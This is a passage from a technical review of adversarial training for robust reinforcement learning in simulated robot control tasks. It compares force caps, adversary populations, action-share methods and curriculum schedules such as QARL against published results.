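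The scoring rule rewards staying up, so a slow, over-cautious gait can score as well as a fast one. The mass factors skip from 0.9 to 1.1, so the unchanged robot is not among the 100 combinations. The sweep can therefore show that learning failed, but not whether a protagonist that did learn gave up nominal performance.

The 2 per cent limit may also exaggerate how sudden the collapse is. If the 700 episodes come equally from the seven training runs, a run that never learned would fail all 100 of its episodes and push every combination over the limit, even if the other six runs were excellent. A steep drop in the score could then mean that one run in seven had begun to fail.

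A final score doesn't distinguish a protagonist that never learned from one that learned and then lost the skill. *UACER* (2025) tests the protagonist every five training rounds and averages the percentage drops from one test to the next, which would help tell the two apart.

### Why the pendulums fail first

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to stability margin, roughly how much disturbance a system can take and still recover. A pendulum has a small margin because gravity amplifies every error. HalfCheetah has a larger one, so the same forces only disturb its running.

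In the earlier one-dimensional example, with motors limited to 1, the margin depends strongly on the system. Replacing the growth factor of 1.1 with a general $a>1$ gives a largest tolerable cap of $1/a$, which is 0.67 at $a=1.5$ and 0.5 at $a=2$. If $a$ is below 1, the system returns to balance by itself. At $a=0.9$, an adversary with a cap of 1 cannot move the tilt from 0 beyond 10, even with the motors off. Raising the cap from 0.3 to 0.9 would therefore cause a collapse at $a=2$ but nothing comparable at $a=0.9$.

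However, Zhai and colleagues did not measure the margins separately. They infer that HalfCheetah has a large margin because the cap made little difference, but that is what the margin is supposed to explain. HalfCheetah may also collapse at some cap above 5.8.

Results on the double pendulum give some independent support. Zhai and colleagues also trained protagonists without an adversary, varying the masses at random over the test range. This should help, since training then covers the masses used in the test, and it did raise the score on the other three tasks. On the double pendulum, it lowered the score from 36.3 to 33.3. They suggest that some random masses make the pendulum top-heavy and hard to stabilise. A harder training environment can therefore reduce performance on a system with little margin for error, even without an adversary.

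It is unclear from the account whether the high caps made the pendulum tasks impossible or just too hard to learn. The constrained method's success does not show that they were possible at full force, because the method restrains the adversary as well as helping the protagonist, and its adversary may never have used all the force available.

### A larger cap need not give a stronger adversary

The rises and falls in Hopper's results are hard to explain by margin alone, since a higher cap should then make the task steadily harder. Zhai and colleagues point to the direction of the force. Hopper moves forwards, and a forward push is more likely to make it fail than a backward one, so an adversary that has learned to push backwards may do little harm even with a large force. They conclude that raising the cap does not necessarily produce a strong enough adversary.

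The cap is a nominal budget, the maximum force the adversary may apply. Effective strength is how much a particular adversary lowers a particular protagonist's return. Suppose a hopping robot earns a return of 3,000 when undisturbed. An adversary with a cap of 2 that pushes it forwards at landing lowers the return to 1,200, while one with a cap of 5 that pushes it backwards lowers the return to 2,500. The first adversary is more effective despite its smaller nominal budget. The second could in principle copy it, since a cap of 5 permits every push that a cap of 2 permits, but it would have to learn those pushes in training.

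The effect of a push also depends on its timing. Pinto and colleagues found that their trained Hopper adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air, and pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction while it was on the ground. The pendulum adversary pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, which forces the cart to speed up and perhaps run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

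A very high cap may hinder the adversary's learning for the same reason it hinders the protagonist's. If the protagonist falls whichever way it is pushed, the adversary cannot tell which push is best. The adversary may then have only crude pushes to use against a protagonist that later improves.

Some of the fluctuation in the sweep, which used seven seeds per cap, may also come from chance. Hopping robots can give very uneven results across seeds at one fixed setting. In the 2026 study of risk-sensitive training, protagonists trained with RARL on a task where a hopper must stand earned an average of 153 against freshly trained adversaries, with a standard deviation of 112 over five seeds. On the walking task, the average was 258 and the standard deviation was 50.

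### One adversary can leave most attacks untried

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, measured how much adversaries with identical budgets can differ. Each adversary adds a disturbance of up to 0.25 to each motor command, while the protagonist's commands range from −1 to 1. The simulator clips the disturbance and the protagonist's command separately. If it clipped their sum, the protagonist could cancel part of the disturbance by keeping its commands at the limit.

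They trained several protagonist–adversary pairs from different seeds, all with the same force cap, and then swapped the adversaries. Each protagonist did well against the adversary it had trained with and extremely badly against those from other runs. Its return was high at the end of training because it had learned to handle one particular adversary.

They illustrate the cause with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary settles on north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and with a higher cap it would learn to lean further. Leaning north leaves it unprepared for a south wind of the same strength, and it may keep leaning and become unstable when there is no wind.

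Vinitsky and colleagues train several adversaries and pick one at random for each episode, so a protagonist that specialises against one is vulnerable to another. Protagonists trained against three adversaries held up when paired with adversaries from other training runs. This could also have happened because those adversaries were weaker, so they also tested the protagonists under changed mass and friction. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. The grid varies mass and friction across a range, and the held-out tests give different body parts different friction. Ant is a four-legged robot.

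| Task and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 |
| Hopper, held out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| HalfCheetah, grid | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 |
| HalfCheetah, held out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant, grid | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 |
| Ant, held out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

On Hopper, going from one adversary to three nearly doubled the return on the grid with the cap unchanged, but on Ant the number of adversaries hardly mattered. Hopper's gain did not extend to three of the eight held-out tests, where protagonists earned only 490 to 610 whether or not they had trained with adversaries. Protagonists trained on random masses and friction earned about 1,700 in those tests. Disturbed motor commands probably cannot reproduce the tests' friction patterns, in which case adding more adversaries would not help.

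A single adversary helped Hopper less in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments than in RARL, and on the grid it slightly lowered the return. They suspect that RARL benefited from its hand-picked points of attack. Their experiments kept the cap at 0.25 throughout, so they do not show whether training against a population of adversaries would still work at a higher cap than training against one.

Vinitsky and colleagues did vary the number of adversaries on Hopper, up to eleven. The return on the held-out tests rose as the number increased to three, then generally declined. Every run used the same total amount of training data, so each adversary in a larger population learned from less of it. They suspect that the protagonist then learned to exploit badly trained opponents, but did not establish this as the cause of the decline.

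*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found that larger populations were more consistently associated with greater robustness in two simple two-player games. It measured robustness by how many training steps a new attacker needed before it could exploit the protagonist. Under this measure, the attacker's training time is a separate budget. A protagonist that withstands a briefly trained attacker may still lose to one with the same force cap that has trained for ten times as long.

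### Training against the worst few

Training against adversaries picked at random from a population spends much of its time on weak ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023, *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*) instead keep ten adversaries, estimate the protagonist's return against each, and update only the three that do the most harm. They then identify the three most harmful again and train the protagonist against them. The adversaries apply forces to chosen points on the body, as in RARL.

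Dong and colleagues prove that using several adversaries does not change the underlying problem. The worst disturbance that ten perfect adversaries can find is the same as the worst that one can find, so the nominal budget stays where it was. The gain lies in the search. Their analysis of randomly drawn, fixed adversaries gives a feel for the numbers. If each draw has a probability $p$ of landing close enough to the worst adversary, at least one of $m$ draws does so with probability

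$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p=0.1$, at least one of ten draws succeeds 65 per cent of the time, and raising that to 95 per cent takes 29 draws. These figures are only a rough guide to the actual method, because its adversaries learn.

Averaging over the worst three adversaries is also meant to keep the policy from becoming too conservative, by reducing the influence of a single extreme case. This works only while the adversaries differ. If all ten learned perfectly, they could all find the same worst disturbance, and the average over three would equal the single worst case. The averaging therefore doesn't reliably protect against a cap that is set too high.

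The table gives normalised returns in a best-response test.

| Task | No adversary | One (RARL) | Random choice from ten | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

HalfCheetah's results barely changed with the cap in the sweep by Zhai and colleagues, but here it loses most of its return against a well-trained opponent. The two experiments test different things. The sweep tested robots with changed masses, which seldom disturb the robot at the worst moment, and it counted a run as a success if the robot lasted long enough, however little reward it earned.

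In a further test on Hopper, Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries in every round instead of the worst three. The best-response score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 and the undisturbed score from 0.95 to 0.86. The protagonist could not withstand the worst of the adversaries it had trained with.

The advantage of many adversaries also depends on the learning algorithm. The scores in the table come from the TRPO algorithm. With PPO, a related method, a single adversary scored 0.88 on Hopper, against 0.87 for the worst three and 0.68 for random choice. A single adversary can evidently be enough when training goes well. Dong and colleagues did not vary the force cap, so the comparison with PPO shows that the algorithm alone can change effective strength.

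### Fixed caps in recent experiments

Recent comparisons test one cap per task and do not repeat the sweep. For example, Reddi and colleagues set the caps by hand for each of 15 tasks in their curriculum study. In 2026, Lee and Lee trained RARL with a cap of 2.5 on a single pendulum and 5 on a double pendulum, using 20 seeds, and then tested it under constant pushes. As in the earlier sweep, the effect depended on the system, but results at one cap per task cannot show where a collapse begins.

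On the single pendulum, the adversary made almost no difference. The cost without disturbance was 0.59 with RARL and 0.61 without an adversary. Under a constant push of 6, the costs were 28.5 with RARL and 28.8 without an adversary. RARL did slightly worse in the worst combination of masses, with a cost of 21.9 compared with 19.4. A fall did not end the episode in this task, so the protagonist could go on learning after a successful attack.

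Lee and Lee compared RARL's learned adversary with random sideways forces on a double pendulum, where a fall ended the episode and brought a penalty. The random forces had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About one in ten exceeded RARL's cap of 5, but their average size was only 2.4. In tests with pushes from 0 to 2, protagonists trained on random forces had lower costs than those trained with RARL. With a push of 4, RARL had the lower cost, though the pendulum still fell in more than half of its episodes.

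Over-conservatism would produce this reversal, in which RARL's protagonists gained under strong pushes and lost under weak ones. Incomplete learning could also contribute. Training RARL again at caps of 2 and 3 would help separate the two explanations, because if the protagonist had been preparing for forces that were too strong, a lower cap should reduce the drop in performance under weak pushes.

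In these simulators the cart's motor can exert a force of 300 in the single-pendulum task and 500 in the double-pendulum task, around a hundred times the adversary's cap. But the adversary pushes the pole directly, while the motor can steady the pole only by moving the cart, which has one metre of track on either side. Comparing the cap with the motor's strength would therefore have wrongly suggested that the adversary was harmless in both tasks.

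## Giving the adversary a share of the control signal

Designers who use a force cap have to choose, for every new robot, which part of the robot to push and how much force to allow, in newtons. Tessler and colleagues' action-robust training replaces both choices with one number, the action share $\alpha$.

### One step in each version

The unstable object from the linear examples shows the difference between the noisy and probabilistic versions. Its tilt follows $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, and the motor accepts commands from −1 to 1. Suppose the tilt is 5, the protagonist pushes back at full strength (−1), the adversary pushes outwards at full strength (+1), and $\alpha=0.1$.

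In the noisy version, the motor executes $0.9(-1)+0.1(+1)=-0.8$, and the tilt moves to $5.5-0.8=4.7$. In the probabilistic version, the motor executes −1 with probability 0.9, which moves the tilt to 4.5, and +1 with probability 0.1, which moves it to 6.5, so the average is also 4.7. However, the noisy adversary shifts the command by 0.2 at every step, while the probabilistic one shifts it by 2 at one step in ten on average. The average squared shift is 0.04 in the noisy version and 0.4 in the probabilistic one, which in general is $1/\alpha$ times as large.

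The protagonist can compensate for the noisy adversary's small constant push as it happens, by commanding −0.67 when it wants a net push of −0.5. In a takeover, its command doesn't reach the motor at that step, so its only defense is to stay in states where a takeover does no lasting harm. In the example, a single takeover pushes any tilt above 8.2 past 10, where the motors can no longer correct it, so a protagonist trained under takeovers benefits from staying below 8.2.

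The noisy version is equivalent to a hard cap of $\alpha$ with motors weakened to $1-\alpha$. The earlier hard-cap calculation therefore applies, and control is possible only if $\alpha/(1-\alpha)\le 1/1.1$, or $\alpha\le 0.476$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the protagonist can hold tilts of up to 8, compared with 10 without an adversary. A noisy share of 0.2 is roughly comparable to Vinitsky and colleagues' populations, whose adversaries added up to 0.25 to commands between −1 and 1. The ratio of adversary to protagonist strength is 0.25 in both cases, but the protagonists in those populations kept the full use of their motors.

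The probabilistic version has no such threshold. Eight takeovers in a row tilt the object from perfect balance to 11.4, whatever the protagonist does. The chance of this in any given eight steps is one in 100 million at $\alpha=0.1$ and about one in 390,000 at $\alpha=0.2$. A solution of the game guarantees a minimum average return, but some individual runs will still fail.

Removing a noisy adversary also changes how the motors respond to the protagonist. At $\alpha=0.1$ the protagonist learns with motors that execute 90 per cent of its command. If the designers then send its commands to the motors unscaled, each command has 11 per cent more effect than in training. At $\alpha=0.4$ the increase would be 67 per cent, which could make a finely tuned controller overshoot.

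### What a share of the motors can reproduce

A blend of two permitted commands is also permitted, as is the adversary's command during a takeover. Neither version can therefore exceed what the motors can deliver, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Designers also don't need access to the simulator's physics or a list of uncertain parameters, which Tessler and colleagues consider a major advantage over other robust methods.

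A disturbance within the motors' strength can still be severe, since a full command in the wrong direction can topple a pendulum. But the adversary can act only through the motors. In the single-pendulum task that Lee and Lee used, a noisy share of 0.1 lets it push the cart with a force of up to 30, a tenth of the motor's maximum. It can't push the pole directly at any share, whereas RARL's adversary can.

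Lee and Lee think action-robust training is better suited to uncertain actions than to persistent disturbances to the dynamics. Baselines with $\alpha=0.1$ did poorly on pendulums in experiments from 2022 and 2026.

### What the theory covers

In the probabilistic version, the expected outcome of a step is $1-\alpha$ times the outcome of the protagonist's action plus $\alpha$ times the outcome of the adversary's, so each side can choose its best action without guessing what the other will do. Tessler and colleagues prove that some optimal protagonist always takes the same action in the same state, and that the order of "max" and "min" doesn't matter.

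In the noisy version the two actions mix before they reach the motor, so the best choice for one side depends on the other's. Tessler and colleagues show the consequence with a game that has a single state and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. At $\alpha=0.1$, a protagonist that always plays +1 meets an adversary that plays −1. The motor executes 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the protagonist instead tosses a coin between +1 and −1, the average reward against an adversary's action $b$ is

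$$\tfrac12(0.9+0.1b)^2+\tfrac12(-0.9+0.1b)^2=0.81+0.01b^2.$$

The protagonist thus secures at least 0.81 by being unpredictable. Under the probabilistic rule, it would have no reason to randomise. Always playing +1 would secure 0.9, because the adversary could at worst execute 0 at a tenth of the steps.

For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues also give an algorithm with a convergence proof. In each round it computes the best protagonist against the current adversary, finds the most damaging adversary action in each state, and moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it. The largest error in the estimated values shrinks each round by at least the factor

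$$1-\eta(1-\gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, each round removes at least 1 per cent of the remaining error if $\eta=1$ and 0.1 per cent if $\eta=0.1$.

This factor does not depend on the share $\alpha$, so the theorem gives no reason to expect slower learning against a stronger adversary. But the proof assumes a finite number of states and an exact solution for the protagonist in every round. With neural networks, Tessler and colleagues take a few gradient steps instead of solving exactly. They use the same procedure as a heuristic for the noisy version, which the proof doesn't cover.

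### The sweep on Hopper

Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG, a learning algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in a given state. On the Hopper task they tried $\alpha$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, varied the number of protagonist updates per adversary update, and compared three exploration methods. They trained each combination with five seeds, then removed the adversary and tested the final policy over 100 episodes with body masses not used in training.

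The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but its results showed no clear pattern as $\alpha$ varied, and slight changes in other settings could change them radically. Tessler and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.1$ for both versions, with ten protagonist updates per adversary update in the probabilistic version and one in the noisy version. For the probabilistic version, they preferred 0.1 to larger values because larger values give the adversary more control.

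The ratio of protagonist to adversary updates affected performance separately from the adversary's share. When Tessler and colleagues reversed the ratio, giving the adversary more updates than the protagonist, performance fell. In theory, this reversal should make no difference in the probabilistic version. They suggest that the protagonist may have received too few updates, or that a better-trained adversary may drive learning faster towards a poor solution. As with a force cap, adversaries with the same nominal budget can differ in effective strength.

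They then applied the Hopper settings to other MuJoCo tasks without retuning. On most of them, both versions beat ordinary DDPG when random actions replaced some of the protagonist's or when the masses changed. The probabilistic version outperformed the other on Hopper, but not on every task.

On InvertedPendulum the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary with this share may be strong enough to prevent balancing. Kamalaruban and colleagues later reported that their training method could handle the inverted pendulum with a noisy share of 0.1. Their method adds random noise to every update of the two policies, which helps training escape the non-equilibrium points where gradient methods can get stuck. This result is only weak evidence that training caused the original failure,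 because that failure involved takeovers, and a noisy share of 0.1 is a milder disturbance.

### Gains without any disturbance

Tessler and colleagues found that both versions also improved nominal performance in most of their tasks. They describe this as a form of regularisation, in which the adversary discourages policies that work only under exact conditions.

To find the source of the gain, Tessler and colleagues let the protagonist act alone during data collection but still computed its updates as if the adversary shared control. Most of the noisy version's gain remained, so that part came from the changed objective. The probabilistic version gained only when the adversary also acted during data collection. Its takeovers send the robot into states it would not otherwise visit, which appears to be useful exploration. The probabilistic version beat the DDPG baseline even without any other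 exploration noise.

If better exploration explains part of the gain, an algorithm that already explores well should benefit less. Results with soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, fit this explanation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) found that SAC with a fixed noisy share reached lower returns than SAC alone. The two groups also used different tasks and settings, so the learning algorithm may not be the only reason their results differ.

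Liu and colleagues also compared noisy shares of 0.01 and 0.2 on three MuJoCo tasks. A share of 0.01 preserved nominal performance, while 0.2 clearly reduced it on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Nominal performance generally fell as the share rose from 0 to 0.2, though not steadily.

When they changed the masses, the larger share gave better results in most environments, but they measured each result as a proportion of the policy's return at the normal mass. A policy that falls from 2,000 to 1,200 keeps 60 per cent of its return and looks more robust than one that falls from 3,000 to 1,500, yet its return is lower at both masses. The comparison therefore shows that the larger share made policies less sensitive to mass, but not necessarily that it increased their return on the altered robot.

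### Adjusting the share during training

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid a separate search for the best share on each task. Their method, A2P, starts the noisy share at 0.1 and adjusts it throughout training according to the distance between the two policies' actions. Each adjustment has four steps:

1. Measure the distance $d$ between the protagonist's action and the adversary's in the current state.
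2. Compare $d$ with a moving average $\bar d$ of earlier distances, and compute $b=\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma(|\bar d-d|)$. The first factor gives the direction of the change and the second its size.
3. Add $c\,b$ to the share, where $c$ is a small constant, and keep the result between 0 and 1.
4. Update the average to $\beta\bar d+(1-\beta)d$, where $\beta$ sets how much weight the past receives.

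Suppose the average distance is 1.0, the current distance is 0.6, and $c=0.01$. If $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function, $b$ is 0.6 and the share rises from 0.1 to 0.106. If the current distance were 1.4, the share would fall to 0.094. The logistic function returns at least 0.5 for any positive difference, so even a difference of 0.001 moves the share by about 0.005. Whether the current distance is above or below average therefore affects the share far more than how far it is from the average.

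Liu and colleagues explain their formula by saying that the attack should weaken when the adversary's action is close to the protagonist's, but the printed formula raises the adversary's share in that case. The formula is still plausible, because the noisy adversary shifts the command by the share times the distance, and raising the share as the distance shrinks helps keep that shift constant. Anyone reproducing the method should check the published code for the direction actually used.

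Neither direction accounts for how much damage an attack does. Two opposed commands may be equally far apart when a hopping robot is in mid-air and when it lands. The rule would adjust the share the same way both times, although the consequences can be very different.

Liu and colleagues tested A2P on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with five seeds and a million training steps per task. Unlike a fixed share, A2P came close to ordinary SAC's returns during training on most tasks. They tested transfer on 121 combinations of mass and friction per task, averaging 160 results for each. A2P was the most robust method on all four tasks, with the clearest advantage on Hopper and Walker. It also beat a version that drew the share at random from a suitable range, so variation alone does not explain the result. But the fixed-share baseline in the main comparison did not use the best share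 for each task, which a designer could find with a sweep.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the adaptation contributed. They varied $\beta$ on Hopper and tested the policies both undisturbed and with false observations:

| $\beta$ | Undisturbed return | Return with false observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,678 | 1,590 |
| 0.5 | 3,043 | 2,621 |
| 1 | 2,972 | 2,566 |

With $\beta=1$, the moving average stays at its initial value of zero. Every measured distance is then above the average, so the printed formula lowers the adversary's share at every adjustment until it reaches zero. Unless $c$ is extremely small, most of the training would be ordinary SAC. Yet the result is almost as good as with $\beta=0.5$, and the standard deviations with false observations are around 800. Either the adaptation added little in this test or the program does not follow the printed formula.

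### Shares that follow the clock or the state

Few later studies vary the adversary's share of the action, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) still describes action robustness as less explored. Some related methods adjust a similar quantity for other kinds of disturbance.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sets how much influence the adversary has during data collection. Its adversary falsifies the robot's observations but does not act on its motors. The adversary had full influence on HalfCheetah and half on the other tasks. Changing the proportion linearly during training gave stronger robustness, particularly on the four-legged Ant. The purpose was to collect difficult data without making the protagonist too pessimistic. This is also a reason to separate the adversary's share of the data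 from its share in the objective, as Tessler and colleagues did in their test of nominal gains.

A schedule can also start where action-robust training ends. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) first uses action-robust training for a drone that must avoid moving obstacles, then exposes the drone to increasingly false observations. Each stage also keeps the errors in the drone's value predictions similar to those of the previous stage, so that the drone doesn't lose what it has learned.

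Under a fixed falsification of its satellite position, the adapted drone completed 99 to 100 per cent of missions. The best robust baseline completed 20 to 24 per cent, fewer than a drone with no robust training. Preparing for one kind of disturbance can evidently make a controller perform worse under another. The improvement came from a schedule on observations, so it is weak evidence about how to schedule $\alpha$.

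Tessler and colleagues suggest letting the share depend on the state, $\alpha(s)$, so that the adversary could have more control where the robot is stable and less where it is about to fall. *LiRA* (2024) learns a state-dependent adversary level in a demonstration on a real robot, although this level is not a share of the motor command. The level started at a middling value in every state and moved towards the extremes during training, with more and more states reaching the strongest level. After 80 minutes, one group of states still had the weakest level. The robot was probably off balance and hard to predict in these states, so LiRA may have limited disturbances that would have tipped it over. But states with strong and weak levels also lay close together, so a slight change in state could abruptly switch the adversary between them.

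Schott and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a state-dependent budget should be moderate. They continued training a trained protagonist for 30 million steps under their rule, which preserves a fixed fraction of the return at stake. Fractions from 0.3 to 0.7 kept performance strong across the whole range of test disturbances, and 0.6 gave the best results.

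## Three schedules compared on the same tasks

A budget can depend on training progress instead of the state. Reddi and colleagues compared three such schedules on 15 simulated tasks. One raises the force cap on a fixed timetable, and another raises it only while the protagonist's return stays above a floor. The third, their own method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), keeps the cap fixed and makes the adversary's choices less random as training goes on. As baselines, they trained protagonists with RARL, whose adversary has its full cap from the start, and with plain SAC, which has no adversary.

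### A timetable for the cap

Sheng, Zhai and colleagues proposed Curriculum Adversarial Training in 2022. In the version that Reddi and colleagues ran, training lasts 200 iterations, and the adversary's strength, as a fraction of its final value, depends only on the iteration number $n$:

$$f(n)=\min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{n-40}{120}\Big)\Big).$$

The adversary has no strength until iteration 40, half strength at 100 and full strength from 160. The protagonist trains for five episodes of up to 500 steps in each iteration, so it learns the task undisturbed for about 100,000 of its 500,000 steps. Reddi and colleagues chose the two turning points by rule of thumb, based partly on earlier trials with hand-made schedules.

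The timetable doesn't depend on what the protagonist has learned. Disturbances start after 40 iterations, so a robot that needs 60 to learn to stand is disturbed before it can, while one that can stand after 10 spends the next 30 without any robust training.

This method's adversary also has no learned policy. At each step, a gradient search adjusts the protagonist's motor command up to 25 times to find a nearby command that lowers the return. The search treats each step separately, so it does not plan a sequence of disturbances. It acts through the motors, whereas the adversaries in RARL and QARL push on the robot's body.

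### A cap that follows the return

Reddi and colleagues devised Force Curriculum as an extra baseline. It draws a force cap from a probability distribution, clips each component of the adversary's action to that cap, and trains both policies for a while before drawing again. The distribution's mean starts near zero. It moves towards full strength while the protagonist's average return is above a floor, and stays put or moves back when the return is below it. On a task where a one-legged robot must hop, the cap rose and fell in this way during training.

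The clipping may hinder the adversary's learning. Suppose its network can output any push from −1 to 1 and the cap is 0.05. Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 both become 0.05, so the adversary gets no evidence about which is better, and almost every output becomes a push at the limit. The two outputs have different effects only once the cap rises above 0.2. Multiplying the output by the cap instead of clipping it would avoid this problem, but Reddi and colleagues did not test that version.

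The published settings do not fully describe Force Curriculum either. They list the same distribution as for QARL, with a mean that falls from 0.05 to 0.001. If those values set the force cap directly, the adversary would weaken over time, so anyone reproducing the method needs to check the published code.

### An adversary that becomes less random

QARL controls the adversary through its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a policy's choices are. It changes the training objective to

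$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\mu,\nu)+\beta H(\mu)-\tau H(\nu),$$

where $H$ is entropy and the temperatures $\beta$ and $\tau$ set how much it counts for each side (Reddi and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the adversary's temperature $\tau$). The adversary minimises this sum, so the last term rewards it for being unpredictable. At a high temperature, it accepts doing less damage in exchange for more randomness.

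The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory for players who choose better actions more often but not always. The adversary's probability of choosing disturbance $w$ in state $s$ is

$$\nu(w\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-J(s,w)/\tau\big),$$

where $J(s,w)$ is the expected return after that disturbance. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the adversary always picks the most damaging option, and if both temperatures fall to zero, the solution becomes a Nash equilibrium.

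Suppose a push to the left leaves the agent with an expected return of 10.00 and a push to the right leaves it with 10.05. At a temperature of 0.05, the adversary chooses left 73 per cent of the time, and at 0.001 it practically always chooses left.

In the theory, the temperature starts at infinity, where the adversary acts completely at random. In the experiments, the mean temperature starts at 0.05, ten times the study's usual starting value for SAC, and falls towards 0.001. The adversary therefore starts out less random than in the theory. If one push lowers the return by 1 more than another, the adversary is already nearly 500 million times as likely to choose it. Where a single push decides the episode, the adversary can therefore target the damaging push from the start, provided it has learned which push that is.

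QARL keeps the nominal budget fixed throughout and raises only the adversary's effective strength. Even a completely random adversary can push at full force, but its pushes tend to cancel. Twenty-five pushes of size 1, each to the left or right at random, typically add up to about 5, while 25 pushes in the same direction add up to 25. Early in training, QARL therefore exposes the agent to large but disorganised forces, whereas the two force schedules expose it to almost no force.

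### One update of the temperature

QARL draws temperatures from a distribution $p$ and updates that distribution by solving

$$\min_{p}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[J(\tau)]\ge\xi,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le\epsilon.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The target $q$ is concentrated near zero, with a mean of 0.001. The update moves $p$ as close to $q$ as possible while keeping the expected return above the floor $\xi$ and changing $p$ by no more than the step limit $\epsilon$.

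At the beginning of training, an update works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws several temperatures around 0.05. At each one it trains the adversary and then the protagonist, and both networks receive the temperature as an input.
2. It runs the two policies against each other and records the temperature and return of each run, until it has 30 runs.
3. It estimates what the return would be under a lower range of temperatures by giving more weight to the runs that happened to be at low temperatures.
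4. Among the distributions that satisfy both limits, it picks the one closest to the target.

Reddi and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.5$, so the largest permitted first step lowers the mean temperature from 0.05 to about 0.043. If the return never fell below the floor, about 13 steps, each as large as permitted, would bring the mean to 0.001. When the return does fall below the floor, the distribution has to stay where it is or move back towards higher temperatures.

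The estimate in the third step is rough. For the largest first step, a run at a temperature of 0.04 counts about eight times as much as one at 0.055. The 30 weighted runs are then about as informative as 10 unweighted ones, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can decide whether the adversary advances.

### The tasks and their caps

The 15 tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. Reddi and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds per task. The table gives the cap on the adversary's force, for which they list no unit, and the return floor that both QARL and Force Curriculum used.

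| Robot (number of tasks) | Where the adversary pushes | Cap | Floor $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum (1) | Both links | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Pendulum (1) | Pole | 0.005 | 10 |
| Cartpole, a pole on a cart (4) | Pole | 0.005 | 10 |
| Ball in Cup (1) | Ball | 0.1 | 10 |
| Reacher, a jointed arm (1) | Arm | 0.1 | 10 |
| Cheetah (1) | Feet and torso | 1 | 40 |
| Hopper (2) | Foot and torso | 1 | 5 |
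| Walker (3) | Feet | 1 | 10 |
| Quadruped, running (1) | Torso | 10 | 50 |
| Quadruped in a maze (extra test) | Whole body | 600 | 2,000 |

The largest cap is 1.2 million times the smallest. Reddi and colleagues chose the caps by hand, aiming for forces strong enough to make the protagonist robust. They set smaller caps for sensitive systems such as Acrobot, where higher forces made the protagonist's policy collapse completely. Every schedule needs its final budget set in advance, and the study does not vary the caps. It therefore compares ways to approach a cap that the designers already think the protagonist can withstand, and does not test whether a schedule would let them use a higher one.

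Most of the floors are also very low. Plain SAC earns 329 on Walker's running task, so a floor of 10 restrains the adversary only when the protagonist is failing almost completely, and does not prevent a loss of 20 or 30 per cent.

### Which test "performance" refers to

Reddi and colleagues summarise the results as percentage changes from plain SAC. Their "robustness" column comes from a transfer test that changes masses or friction and has no adversary. Their "performance" column reports the best-response test, although they discuss it at one point as nominal performance. The average returns they print for every task show this. In the best-response test, the changes average −5.6 per cent for RARL, −17.9 per cent for the timetable and −14.7 per cent for Force Curriculum, almost exactly the published figures. Undisturbed returns would have given +1.7 per cent for RARL.

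QARL's returns in that test average +7.6 per cent, although the published summary gives +4.2 per cent. The lower figure appears in both the 2023 version of the paper and the 2024 conference version. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

The next table adds the median task for each method, calculated from the same printed returns. MixedNE-LD is Kamalaruban and colleagues' noisy-update method.

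| Method | Best-response test, mean | Median task | Changed mass or friction, mean | Median task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +2.1% | +48.7% | +25.6% |
| RARL | −5.7% | −0.3% | +10.1% | +3.2% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | −9.1% | +20.0% | +4.4% |
| Timetable | −18.0% | −0.8% | +11.7% | +4.1% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −7.8% | −3.3% | −1.7% |

QARL leads on every measure, but its lead on a typical task is much smaller than its average lead. The timetable's mean loss of 18 per cent comes almost entirely from about half the tasks. On the rest, the protagonists trained with the timetable did about as well as plain SAC or better.

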